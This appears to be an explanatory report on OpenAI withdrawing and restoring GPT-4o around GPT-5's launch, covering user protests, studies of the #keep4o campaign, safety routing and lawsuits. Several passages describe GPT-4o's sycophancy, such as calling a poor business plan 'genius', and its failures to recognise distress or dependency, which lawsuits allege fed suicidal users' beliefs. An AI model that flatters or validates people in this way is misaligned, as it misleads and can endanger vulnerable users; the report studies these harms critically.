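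### Four complaints, and what answered them

The protesters had several grievances, and bringing back GPT-4o could settle only some of them.

Altman said that GPT-5 seemed "way dumber" on Thursday, its first day, because the "autoswitcher," meaning the router, had broken and was down for much of the day. He did not explain the failure. Presumably hard questions went to the fast model, and people took its answers for the best GPT-5 could do. OpenAI repaired the router and adjusted its decision boundary, which sets how hard a question must be to go to the reasoning model. Altman also promised to show users which model was answering.

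The breakdown probably doesn't explain all the disappointment. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that making routing work is "very nontrivial." He suspects, but can't confirm, that GPT-5's router sometimes sends parts of one question to different models, whose answers then contradict each other. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, blamed the model itself, which he said was "not noticeably better" than GPT-4.

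**Broken workflows.** *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some subscribers had built their working routines around a particular model and lost it overnight. Even a better model can break such a routine, because prompts tuned over months for one model may not work on another. The router also meant that users could no longer be sure the same kind of question would go to the same model each time.

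Plus subscribers could at first send 80 messages to GPT-5 every three hours and 200 a week to GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI raised these limits to 160 and 3,000, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025). The increases came within days of the launch.

Users found GPT-5's replies short and impersonal. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* describes people who were used to GPT-4o's tone and did not find it in the new model. OpenAI had expected some users to want a different tone and launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities, including Listener, which was meant to be "warm and laid-back." Few of the users who complained may have found that setting, or it may not have given them what they missed about GPT-4o.

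| Complaint | What bringing back old models did | What OpenAI changed in GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker answers on the first day | Gave paying users an alternative | Repaired and adjusted the router; offered "Auto," "Fast" and "Thinking" as choices |
| Broken workflows | Solved most cases for paying users, except those who relied on GPT-4.5 without the Pro plan | Manual choice made answers more predictable |
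| Lower usage limits | Little | Doubled one limit and raised the other fifteenfold |
| Colder tone | Solved it for paying users who chose GPT-4o | Warmer default personality from 15 August |

BGR took the new choices as a sign that a single system that automatically decides when to reason "isn't working as intended." That overstates the case a little, since "Auto" remained the default and OpenAI expected most people to keep it. But OpenAI had set out to simplify the menu, and a week after launch, Plus subscribers who turned on the extra models had more options than GPT-5 alone had offered.

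### A warmer GPT-5

On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality "warmer and more familiar," after users called the first version too reserved and professional. The change added small acknowledgements, such as "Good question," "Great start," or a brief recognition of the user's circumstances. Altman had said the new personality should be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o."

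OpenAI said that sycophancy had not increased on the same internal tests it had used for GPT-5's launch. Unlike in April, it had such tests, and it told users what to expect, with examples. But OpenAI defined sycophancy in the release note as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere," which leaves out agreeing with a bad plan in a neutral tone. A model can also pass the tests and still irritate people, because users in Noshin and colleagues' data recognized flattery partly by stock praise at the start of a reply.

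In the longer term, OpenAI wanted users to adjust the tone themselves, which would spare it from finding one tone that suits everybody. But someone who wants to hear that their plan to sell doorstops is brilliant will choose the friendliest setting, so OpenAI has to make sure that even with that setting, the model raises practical problems such as paying the rent. OpenAI said that all four personalities it launched with GPT-5 met its internal standard on sycophancy.

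### Why a retired model could return within days

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu, but developers were still using it through the API, where OpenAI had announced no plan to retire it. When Altman promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back, some ChatGPT users had not yet received GPT-5. Large organizations and universities on the Enterprise and Edu plans were not due to get it until the following week. According to MacRumors, Apple's assistant Siri, which can pass questions to ChatGPT, was to keep using the earlier models until Apple released its next operating system.

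Sources disagree about whether ChatGPT's paid plans other than Plus kept access to older models. BGR says that Pro, Team and Enterprise users could use them from the start. The Decoder's undated *ChatGPT users can enable a setting to continue accessing legacy models* describes such a setting without saying which plans had it. The release notes that Willison quotes make no exception for Pro or Team, and OpenAI later wrote that Plus and Pro users had asked for GPT-4o back. The likeliest explanation is that the more expensive plans had a setting that many of their subscribers never noticed, in which case OpenAI only had to extend it to Plus.

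Restoring GPT-4o in August was a much smaller task for engineers than the April rollback. They had to put the model back on the menu, connect that option to servers running GPT-4o, and make sure there were enough servers.

OpenAI did not publish how much extra computing capacity it needed to bring back GPT-4o. An extra model needs its own machines, including spare ones for busy hours. In an invented example, the people who return to GPT-4o keep 100 machines busy on average. If GPT-5 handled their questions along with everyone else's, 10 spare machines might be enough. A small separate group has sharper peaks in demand and might need 40, so keeping GPT-4o would take 30 more machines. The example assumes that both models need about the same computing per answer, but OpenAI has not disclosed those amounts.

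OpenAI was short of computing capacity that week. API traffic had about doubled in a day, and Altman warned of constraints ahead. He later said OpenAI would prioritize paying ChatGPT users, then demand from existing API customers, then the quality of the free service. OpenAI returned GPT-4.5 only to subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan because "it costs a lot of GPUs," the chips that run the models.

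Turley denied that cost was why OpenAI removed GPT-4o. "It definitely wasn't a cost thing," he told The Verge (Heath, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, which survives in a copy). He said OpenAI wanted simplicity, because most people don't want to work out which model suits which question. His denial is plausible for GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept running for developers anyway. But the treatment of GPT-4.5 shows that cost helped decide which models came back, and for whom. Cost may also be why free users were left out, since offering GPT-4o to all of them could have required far more machines than offering it to subscribers.

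### Which GPT-4o came back

OpenAI did not name the version it restored. Its model release notes list the rollback of 29 April and the change to GPT-4o's system instructions on 12 May, then no further update to the model before August. The restored GPT-4o was therefore probably the late March version that the April rollback had brought back, with slightly different instructions. It was almost certainly not the April version that had called a silly business plan "genius."

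The evidence is indirect, because OpenAI had said in April that it was working on further improvements and may not have announced every one.

### The reverse of April

In April OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. It brought GPT-4o back in August because users missed it, although GPT-5 had scored much better on OpenAI's own sycophancy tests. OpenAI had already acknowledged in GPT-5's launch post that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, but said that the model's other gains made up for this.

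That may have been true on average. Turley told Heath that ChatGPT's usage had risen since the launch and that the critics were a "vocal set of power users." But an average can rise while a minority loses something it values highly. Good average ratings in April did not reveal the people whom flattery might harm, and rising usage in August did not reveal those who missed the old model. OpenAI learned about both groups mainly from public complaints.

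The complaints were easier to interpret in August than in April. OpenAI had announced the replacement and the new model had a new name, so users knew the model had changed. Many of the April critics were onlookers mocking the chatbot, while the August protesters wanted back a model they used every day, and some told OpenAI on Reddit that they had canceled their subscriptions.

### What Altman said about attachment

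In a post on X dated 11 August, which Kellogg (2025) transcribed from screenshots in *Bluesky Thread*, Altman called people's attachment to particular models "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models that people relied on in their work had been a mistake. He wrote that OpenAI had been tracking this attachment for about a year, and that these were his own thoughts and not yet the company's official position.

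Altman thought the right response was fairly clear when a chatbot reinforces the delusions of a user in a fragile state. He worried more about subtler cases, such as a person who feels better after each conversation while the chatbot nudges them away from their longer-term well-being, or who wants to use ChatGPT less and feels unable to. If people were getting good advice and their satisfaction with life rose over years, he would count that as a success, even if they relied on ChatGPT a lot. But he said the prospect of people trusting it with their most important decisions "makes me uneasy."

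Altman's remedy relied partly on measurement, since ChatGPT can ask people how they are doing with their goals. But their answers are poor evidence of the subtler harm, because the user in his example thinks the conversations are helping.

At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman said that OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. The company had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome a better model. He also said that only "a very small percentage" of users were in parasocial, or one-sided, relationships. Even one in a thousand ChatGPT users, a figure chosen only for illustration, would be 700,000 people a week. Asked whether he had felt any grief over the loss of GPT-4o, Altman replied, "I had not an ounce of that."

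In January 2026, OpenAI gave more practical official reasons for bringing GPT-4o back. It wrote that some Plus and Pro subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The need for more time justifies keeping a model for a few months, but subscribers could go on preferring its warmth indefinitely. In August 2025, OpenAI gave no end date, saying only that it would depend on usage.

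### Bringing back a model with a known fault

Days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI published a post admitting that GPT-4o had sometimes "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency." Casey Fiesler, a professor cited by Willison, drew attention to the post when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. OpenAI then restored the model to users, including people who had protested because they felt so attached to it. VentureBeat warned that its return could continue to fuel some users' "intense emotional fixations."

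The way GPT-4o came back probably made this worse. Before August it was the default, and most people used it without choosing it. After its return, its users were subscribers who had picked it over a newer model, so a larger share of them would have been strongly attached to it. The X user roon wrote that he had received many messages asking for GPT-4o's return that were "clearly written by 4o," and called this hair-raising. Another user replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o hadn't written them. Neither offered evidence about who had.

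Others criticized OpenAI for the opposite reason. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that a $20 monthly fee left many vulnerable users "in the lurch." OpenAI's division between paying and free users is hard to justify on principle. If GPT-4o harmed people who depended on it, a subscription did not protect them, and if losing it suddenly harmed them, free users were harmed too.

Fiesler saw that the decision was difficult because ChatGPT should be more careful with people who ask it for life advice, but those who already rely on it may suffer if that support disappears without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* concluded that companies should give people at least several months to move from one model to another, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. GPT-4o's fault was serious for some people but hardly catastrophic in that sense, so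 by that standard OpenAI should not have removed it overnight and was right to bring it back.

Refusing to restore GPT-4o would not have kept everyone away from it. Willison expected that some determined users might move to other chat services that ran GPT-4o through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues first tested both, GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app, so people who left to follow the model might have been worse off. This is a reason to keep GPT-4o in the app for a limited time, with extra protection for people in distress, but in August OpenAI announced neither an end date nor any safeguard specific to the restored model.

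## What users had come to depend on

People wanted GPT-4o back for different reasons, and one person could have several. Suppose a man who sells doorstops has spent months refining a prompt that makes GPT-4o describe his products in his own voice. He also tells the chatbot about his day every evening, and he pays for ChatGPT partly because he can pick his model. When OpenAI removes GPT-4o, he loses a prompt that worked, some company and his choice of model. With a few months' notice he could rewrite the prompt, but notice would do little to replace the evening conversations.

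Three researchers have used the protesters' posts to estimate how common each of these losses was.

### The posts and how the researchers sorted them

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 public English-language posts from 381 accounts on X. The posts used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, the days around GPT-4o's removal and return. Two researchers read each post and marked which of ten themes it contained, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to get work done faster. A theme counted only if both had marked it, and 59 percent of the posts contained none.

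*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones, all from 8 and 9 August. More than 90 percent came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito sorted each post into one of six categories, had GPT-5 Thinking do the same separately, and settled any disagreements.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which appeared in August 2026, has by far the largest sample. Wu, an independent researcher, gathered 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag, in 38 languages and from 6,270 accounts. The posts run from August 2025 to March 2026, so they cover both times OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort them by topic, by the reason given for keeping GPT-4o, and by what the writer demanded.

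People who welcomed GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had no reason to use #keep4o, so the percentages from Lai and Wu describe the protest and can't be read as shares of ChatGPT's users. The percentages also count posts rather than people. Ten accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts in Lai's sample, and the accounts in Wu's sample averaged nearly ten posts each.

Wu's sorting is the least well checked. So far Wu has checked GPT-4o mini's categories against other coders' judgments only for reasons, not for topics or demands, on a sample of 200 posts. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, one human reader and the majority of five language models scored between 0.52 and 0.80 on the six main reasons. That is good enough to identify broad patterns but not small differences.

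Wu's study may also not be independent of the campaign to restore GPT-4o. In May 2026, three months before Wu's paper came out, the #Keep4o Community (2026) published a proposal for restoring the model that cited an analysis of exactly 61,846 posts. Either Wu shared the data with the campaign or the campaign helped collect it. The counts may still be right, but someone with no stake in the outcome should repeat them.

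### Work built around one version

Some protesters described GPT-4o as a tool they had learned to use well. One wrote under the hashtag Lai studied that the model had been a partner in a creative business and that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business." Willison singled out a Reddit comment from someone who used GPT-4o for creative collaboration and long role-playing stories. The commenter accepted that GPT-5 was stronger at coding and reasoning, but couldn't work with it in the same way.

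Lai finds "instrumental dependency" in 13 percent of posts, but work seems to make up only a small part of that. The researchers marked just 55 posts, or 3.7 percent, for productivity and one for relying on the model to make decisions. The rest must come from a different theme, most likely "personal relevance," which covers feeling respected and understood by the model.

Wu's results are similar. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 11 percent mentioned personalized help or a shared history of working together, which was the least common of the six main reasons. Nearly two thirds of those posts also mentioned trust or an emotional bond.

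Using GPT-4o for work may still have mattered more than these numbers suggest. A programmer whose prompts stop working can switch to the API or rewrite them, and has little reason to post under a campaign's hashtag. Social media therefore probably undercounts people who were briefly held up at work, compared with people who felt they had lost a friend.

### GPT-4o as a companion

In 33.0 percent of the posts Lai studied, the writer treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, and in 22.5 percent as a companion. Lai also gives an overall figure of 27 percent for emotional attachment, which newspapers have repeated. Because that is lower than 33.0 percent, it must leave out at least some of the posts that treated the model as more than a tool but not as a companion.

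Some people had named their chatbot and did not believe that the person they knew could exist on another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another regretted not having been able to say goodbye to Hugh, an "emotional support cryptid." Lai cites earlier research on users of the companion apps Replika and Soulmate, who grieved when the companies changed or closed them. ChatGPT, though, was a general-purpose assistant, and most of its users never meant to find a companion there.

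Lai thinks this belief explains why people protested instead of leaving. Customers unhappy with a service can usually go elsewhere, but someone who thinks Rui exists only in GPT-4o can't switch without losing him. Wu's data fit this, since only 2.3 percent of posts were mainly about alternatives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, did find a few users trying to rebuild the model on their own computers with the help of the API.

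Naito found expressions of attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Naito attributes this to culture, citing research that found Japanese people tend to define themselves through their relationships, while Westerners tend to see themselves as separate individuals.

The gap between the Japanese and English figures may be partly a product of the method. Naito put emotionally ambiguous posts in the more emotional category and notes that they were more common in Japanese, so the rule would have raised the Japanese figure more. A third of the English posts fitted no category, often because they were memes or in-jokes, so the English sample may have contained more onlookers. Naito also reports an agreement with GPT-5 Thinking of 0.82 after correcting for chance, but the two disagreed on 27 of 150 posts, which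 makes 82 percent the uncorrected figure. The corrected score should be about 0.70, which is still respectable.

Attachment to GPT-4o extended beyond English speakers. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, summarizing a Wired report, describes Chinese users who reached ChatGPT through VPNs because it is blocked in China, and who wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, to complain.

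As Lai points out, all of these people were writing for an audience, so any one of them may have exaggerated their grief. But hundreds of people who expressed the same feeling in their own words probably didn't all invent it.

### Losing the choice

One poster quoted by Lai wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. In a petition titled *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, which had 513 signatures, self-described paying users objected to OpenAI routing GPT-4o conversations into GPT-5. They said they wanted only what OpenAI had offered them.

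Lai's main claim is that losing the choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest about rights. To test it, she used a program that searched every post for set phrases and scored it from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described the loss of choice. She then checked whether the post also used the language of rights, such as consent or a voice in decisions, or the language of friendship and grief.

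| How the post described losing the choice | Posts | Used the language of rights | Used the language of friendship or grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion, with words like "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

People who said that OpenAI had forced the change on them were more than three times as likely as others to talk about rights, but no more likely to talk about grief. This supports the idea that anger about the decision was separate from sadness about the model. But the effect rests on 16 of 31 posts (51.6 percent), compared with about five if the rate had been the same as in the other groups. People who said only that OpenAI had taken away a choice talked about rights no more often than everyone else.

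The test also can't show the change Lai describes from private complaint to public protest, because every post in her sample already carried the campaign's hashtag, leaving no private complaints for comparison. Someone who writes "forced" may also have been thinking in terms of rights from the start, in which case the two measures pick up the same attitude. Lai calls the results associations, but the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) says her study proves that the uprising was "a mathematically predictable reaction," and that people whose agency is violated are twice as likely to join it. Her study did not measure how likely anyone was to join.

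The posts Wu analyzed give some independent support. Users' rights and the legitimacy of OpenAI's decision appeared in 29 percent of the posts that gave a reason, and a third of those posts gave no other reason. No other main reason was given alone as often. So for some people the principle was reason enough, whatever they thought of GPT-4o.

Users also demanded more than the model itself. Of the posts that made a demand, Wu counted 46 percent that called on OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, and 42 percent that asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. The count understates demand for GPT-4o, because the coding rules did not treat a hashtag as a demand, and everyone who wrote #keep4o was in a sense asking OpenAI to keep the model.

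OpenAI removed GPT-4o overnight in August 2025, but in January 2026 it gave 15 days' notice of the model's retirement in February. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, which suggests that people were not mainly objecting to the suddenness. That fits Lai's view, since OpenAI had made the decision alone both times. But protesters had also learned in August that protest could work, and by February they had a movement ready to do it again.

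### Was GPT-4o more empathetic?

Many protesters said that the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's ten messages in each. Eight conversations dealt with mental health topics such as grief, panic attacks and burnout. The other six imitated conversations with a companion, including one in which a lonely retiree was becoming dependent on the chatbot.

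The researchers ran each script five times through the API with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and collected 2,100 replies. A language model then scored every reply for six qualities on a ten-point scale.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

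The small differences in empathy between GPT-4o and the newer models could easily be chance. In the mental health conversations alone, the newer models scored about a tenth of a point higher. The other two qualities did change. The newer models recognized danger more often, but were also more willing to give advice that should come from a professional.

The average scores don't show the worst moments in individual conversations. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes distress. GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the conversation with the retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's hardly changed. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5-mini with the person having panic attacks, scoring 9.68 to 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice.

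These results are good evidence that newer models can answer with as much empathy as GPT-4o when the situation calls for it. They are much weaker evidence about what ChatGPT's users experienced, because every model in the study had a system prompt telling it to be supportive and warm. Users were complaining about how cold GPT-5 was without that instruction. OpenAI agreed to some extent, since it made GPT-5's default personality warmer a week after launch.

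Keeman and Keeman may also have tested the wrong models. The protesters were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 and its successors, not with GPT-5-mini. The paper does not say which version of GPT-4o it tested, and the API's ordinary GPT-4o was older than the one in ChatGPT. The Hans India reports that fans found this older version a poor substitute for the more talkative one behind "chatgpt-4o-latest."

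Nearly all the empathy scores were close to 9, which leaves little room for one model to stand out. No human clinician checked the scores, and the first author founded the company that makes the scoring software. Software that gives high marks for validation may also give them for flattery.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that people loved GPT-4o for its unpredictability and remembered its occasional striking insights. This is the least convincing part of the paper, because GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's and less than o4-mini's, yet no one campaigned to keep o4-mini. They argue that o4-mini was mainly a model for developers, but it was also in ChatGPT's menu. A simpler explanation is that users said "empathy" when describing tone, praise and familiarity because it was the closest word they had.

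### How many people were affected

When OpenAI announced the second retirement in January 2026, it wrote that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. It did not say how many people that was, so others estimated it. Quiroz-Gutierrez got 100,000 from an estimated 100 million daily users, and AIChief got 800,000 from about 800 million weekly users. The 800,000 figure has spread most widely.

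The larger figure applies a daily share to a weekly total. That would be correct only if GPT-4o's users chose it as often as other people opened ChatGPT. Suppose the average person uses ChatGPT on three days a week and GPT-4o's users choose it on six (both numbers invented). Then:

- On an average day ChatGPT has 800 million × 3/7, or about 343 million, users.
- Of these, 0.1 percent, or 343,000, choose GPT-4o.
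- Each of them comes back on six days out of seven, so over a week there are 343,000 × 7/6, or 400,000, different people.

The most reasonable estimate is a few hundred thousand people a week. The figure of 800,000 is likely too high, because people attached to a model probably use it more often than average. The figure of 100,000 is too low, because if 800 million people use ChatGPT at least once a week, an average day must have at least 114 million users, even if nobody comes twice. These estimates assume that OpenAI meant 0.1 percent of each day's users, as PiunikaWeb (2026) also understood it.

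The protesters call the 0.1 percent a "manufactured statistic," first because most ChatGPT users were on the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o. That is true, and it makes the percentage a poor measure of how popular the model was with users who could choose it. If, for illustration, 20 million people were paying for ChatGPT, 343,000 a day would be about 1.7 percent of them. But the objection doesn't change the number of people affected.

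The movement also says that OpenAI drove people away from GPT-4o before counting them. Since August the model had not been the default, so subscribers had to pick it from a menu. From late September, OpenAI sometimes sent emotional conversations to a different model even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. In the movement's own survey, 79 percent of the people who relied on GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said this routing made it harder or impossible to use. The 0.1 percent figure left out anyone who had stopped using GPT-4o before January and anyone who wanted it but couldn't pay for it. OpenAI therefore probably counted fewer people than had depended on the model in August.

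Petitions are a weaker guide. The main one had just over 13,000 signatures on 2 February 2026, according to PiunikaWeb, and more than 22,000 by 18 February, according to Gizmochina (2026). People could sign without having used GPT-4o. PiunikaWeb also dates the petition to April 2025, months before GPT-5 came out, so some early signers may have had another grievance. PiunikaWeb also says that 47 percent of paying users subscribed mainly for GPT-4o, citing a report it does not name. With 20 million subscribers, that would be 9.4 million people, about 27 times the 343,000 who may have been choosing the model each day by January.

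In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition and detection method, and the company called it an initial analysis. It covers all of ChatGPT, which by then ran mostly on GPT-5. If it is even roughly right, more people were attached to ChatGPT than were still choosing GPT-4o, so removing GPT-4o alone would not have solved the problem.

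### Attachment as a harm

According to one reading, users' attachment was a harm caused by the model's flattery. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked, and the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic chatbot even though it misled them. If flattery both harms people and makes them want more of it, their wish to keep GPT-4o is weak evidence that it was good for them, and a petition has the same flaw as the thumbs-up data that OpenAI used in April.

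OpenAI warned early on, in a report quoted by PolitiFact, that users "might form social relationships with the AI, reducing their need for human interaction." Wu notes that the company later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November 2025, roon, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon.

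Those randomized experiments are the strongest evidence for this interpretation, though they did not track attachment over months. Keeman and Keeman also found that GPT-4o was worse at noticing when someone was in danger, which matters most for people who depend on it for support.

The cases of serious harm, some of which have led to lawsuits, are harder to interpret. The Decoder reports that the Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. But by Wu's count GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so most cases of any kind from that period would involve it. To show that GPT-4o was worse than other models, the group would need to know how many people used each one and for how long.

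Naito also argues that once people are attached to a model, they experience any change to it as the loss of a companion, even a change that makes it safer. If a company waits for clear proof of harm, its most vulnerable users may be the ones who resist the fix most. On this view, OpenAI should have acted before the attachment formed, and restoring GPT-4o in August made its eventual removal more painful.

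### Attachment as something of value

The protesters argue that GPT-4o did them good and that OpenAI had no right to overrule them. Many were lonely, disabled or ill, and had not found another patient listener who was available at any hour. They reject the idea that a bond is unhealthy just because one side of it is software. They also point out that OpenAI had invited such bonds, since Altman posted the word "her," the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI, when GPT-4o launched. Of the posts in Wu's data that made a demand, about 13 percent objected to the way others portrayed GPT-4o's users, for example as addicted or deluded.

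Wu argues more generally that a model becomes more valuable to its users as they build up a history with it and learn how to get the best from it. A new model may be better on average and still be worth less to a person who has to start again.

Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people who are socially ostracized or neurodivergent may benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some people losing GPT-4o could grieve as they would for a close friend. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist Quiroz-Gutierrez also interviewed, found the attachment unsurprising because people form strong feelings for cars and houses too. Neither had researched the question, and their remarks make a benefit plausible but don't show how common it is.

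The movement's survey had 604 respondents. Three quarters reported more human connection since using GPT-4o, and only 1 percent reported worse social lives. Of those who used it as an accessibility aid, 47 percent said their therapist viewed it positively and none reported a negative view. But the respondents were people who cared enough about GPT-4o to answer, so people whom it had harmed or who had lost interest in it were unlikely to take part. The movement's collection of more than 1,070 testimonials has the same weakness. In one, a user credits GPT-4o with curing five years of irritable bowel syndrome in two weeks, and nobody can tell from such a story what the chatbot contributed.

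The two readings may both be right about different people, or about the same person at different times. Neither explains much about users who needed GPT-4o for work or who objected to its removal on principle. Flattery doesn't explain why a tested prompt stops working, and a person can resent losing a choice without feeling anything for the model.

A better test would take people who had relied on GPT-4o and track their sleep, friendships and mental health for several months after they lost it. The first reading would gain support if most of them recovered and saw more of other people, and the second if they got worse and stayed worse. None of the three studies of the protest followed individuals this way, and Wu's posts end six weeks after the retirement.

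Even strong evidence that users benefited would not settle what they are entitled to. A monthly subscription does not normally oblige a company to run the same software forever, but users can reasonably expect notice and help with moving. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways of carrying part of a relationship over to a new one. The movement wants more, and has asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's text-only weights so that anyone could run it. People who value the model would then no longer depend on OpenAI's decisions. But if the attachment is harmful, publishing the weights would be the worst outcome, because OpenAI could no longer add safeguards to GPT-4o or withdraw it.

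## The limits on the restored GPT-4o and its second withdrawal, September 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six months after bringing it back in August 2025. From September, though, another model answered some messages from subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Turley explained that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics," the router could pass a message to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to handle it with extra care. Routing applied to each message separately, so any switch was temporary. Users could ask ChatGPT which model was active.

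### Choosing GPT-4o and getting another model

Suppose a user has picked GPT-4o from the menu and asks for a product description, which GPT-4o writes. He then mentions that he hasn't slept for a week and can't see the point of carrying on, and the router sends that message to GPT-5. When he asks for an invoice template, GPT-4o answers again. The menu shows GPT-4o the whole time. GPT-5's reply is now part of the conversation GPT-4o is responding to, which may affect GPT-4o's tone.

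The router added a step between selecting GPT-4o in the menu and reaching the model, and only OpenAI controlled that step. The company had a good reason to add it, because it had restored GPT-4o in August without any safeguard specific to that model.

Many subscribers were angry anyway. They could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One user quoted in the article calls the model menu "basically UI theater." Altman had promised in August to show users which model was answering, but a month later they had to ask the chatbot, and chatbots can be wrong about themselves, as Grok was in July. OpenAI later put a note reading "Used GPT-5" under some of the rerouted replies. A user quotes OpenAI's explanation of the note in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*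 (2025), a thread on the company's developer forum.

The Decoder noticed that the purpose had widened. OpenAI had first described this kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress," whereas Turley's wording covered any sensitive or emotional topic. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 10,000 messages come from people in real distress. The router catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,950, which is 199 messages. More than four in five switches then affect someone who is not in distress, such as a novelist working on a funeral scene. If OpenAI loosens the rule so that the router catches 48 but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it reaches three more people in distress and makes about 300 more unwanted switches. That may well be worth it, but it would also explain why so many people who were not in distress felt the router was aimed at them.

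OpenAI also updated its default model. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the 3 October update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards for people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. The update did not change GPT-4o's weights, so people who had chosen GPT-4o could benefit only when the router moved them to another model.

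The router also makes research on the app harder. If Kirgis and colleagues ran any of their ChatGPT conversations after OpenAI switched the router on, GPT-5 may have written some of the replies they attributed to GPT-4o. That could partly explain why GPT-4o behaved so much better in the app than through the API.

### The lawsuits

Families of people who died after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI, as have some users who lived through a mental health crisis. Many of them blame GPT-4o for validating beliefs and feelings that it should have questioned. Their claims about the chatbot's role remain allegations.

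Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. On 6 November, two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide, as Fortune (2025) reported. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. They say that Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, and that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. These accusations concern GPT-4o from its first version, so OpenAI can't answer them by pointing to its withdrawal of the April 2025 update.

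The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is a defective product that OpenAI sold without adequate warning. Their lawyers list as defects its memory of intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, heightened sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. They would also have to persuade a court that these features caused the harm, which is difficult when a person was already ill or in crisis.

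In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 suits from four counties so that one judge could handle them together. OpenAI supported the grouping. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, opposed it. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge took over. IBTimes UK counted at least 18 suits in the coordinated proceeding by June.

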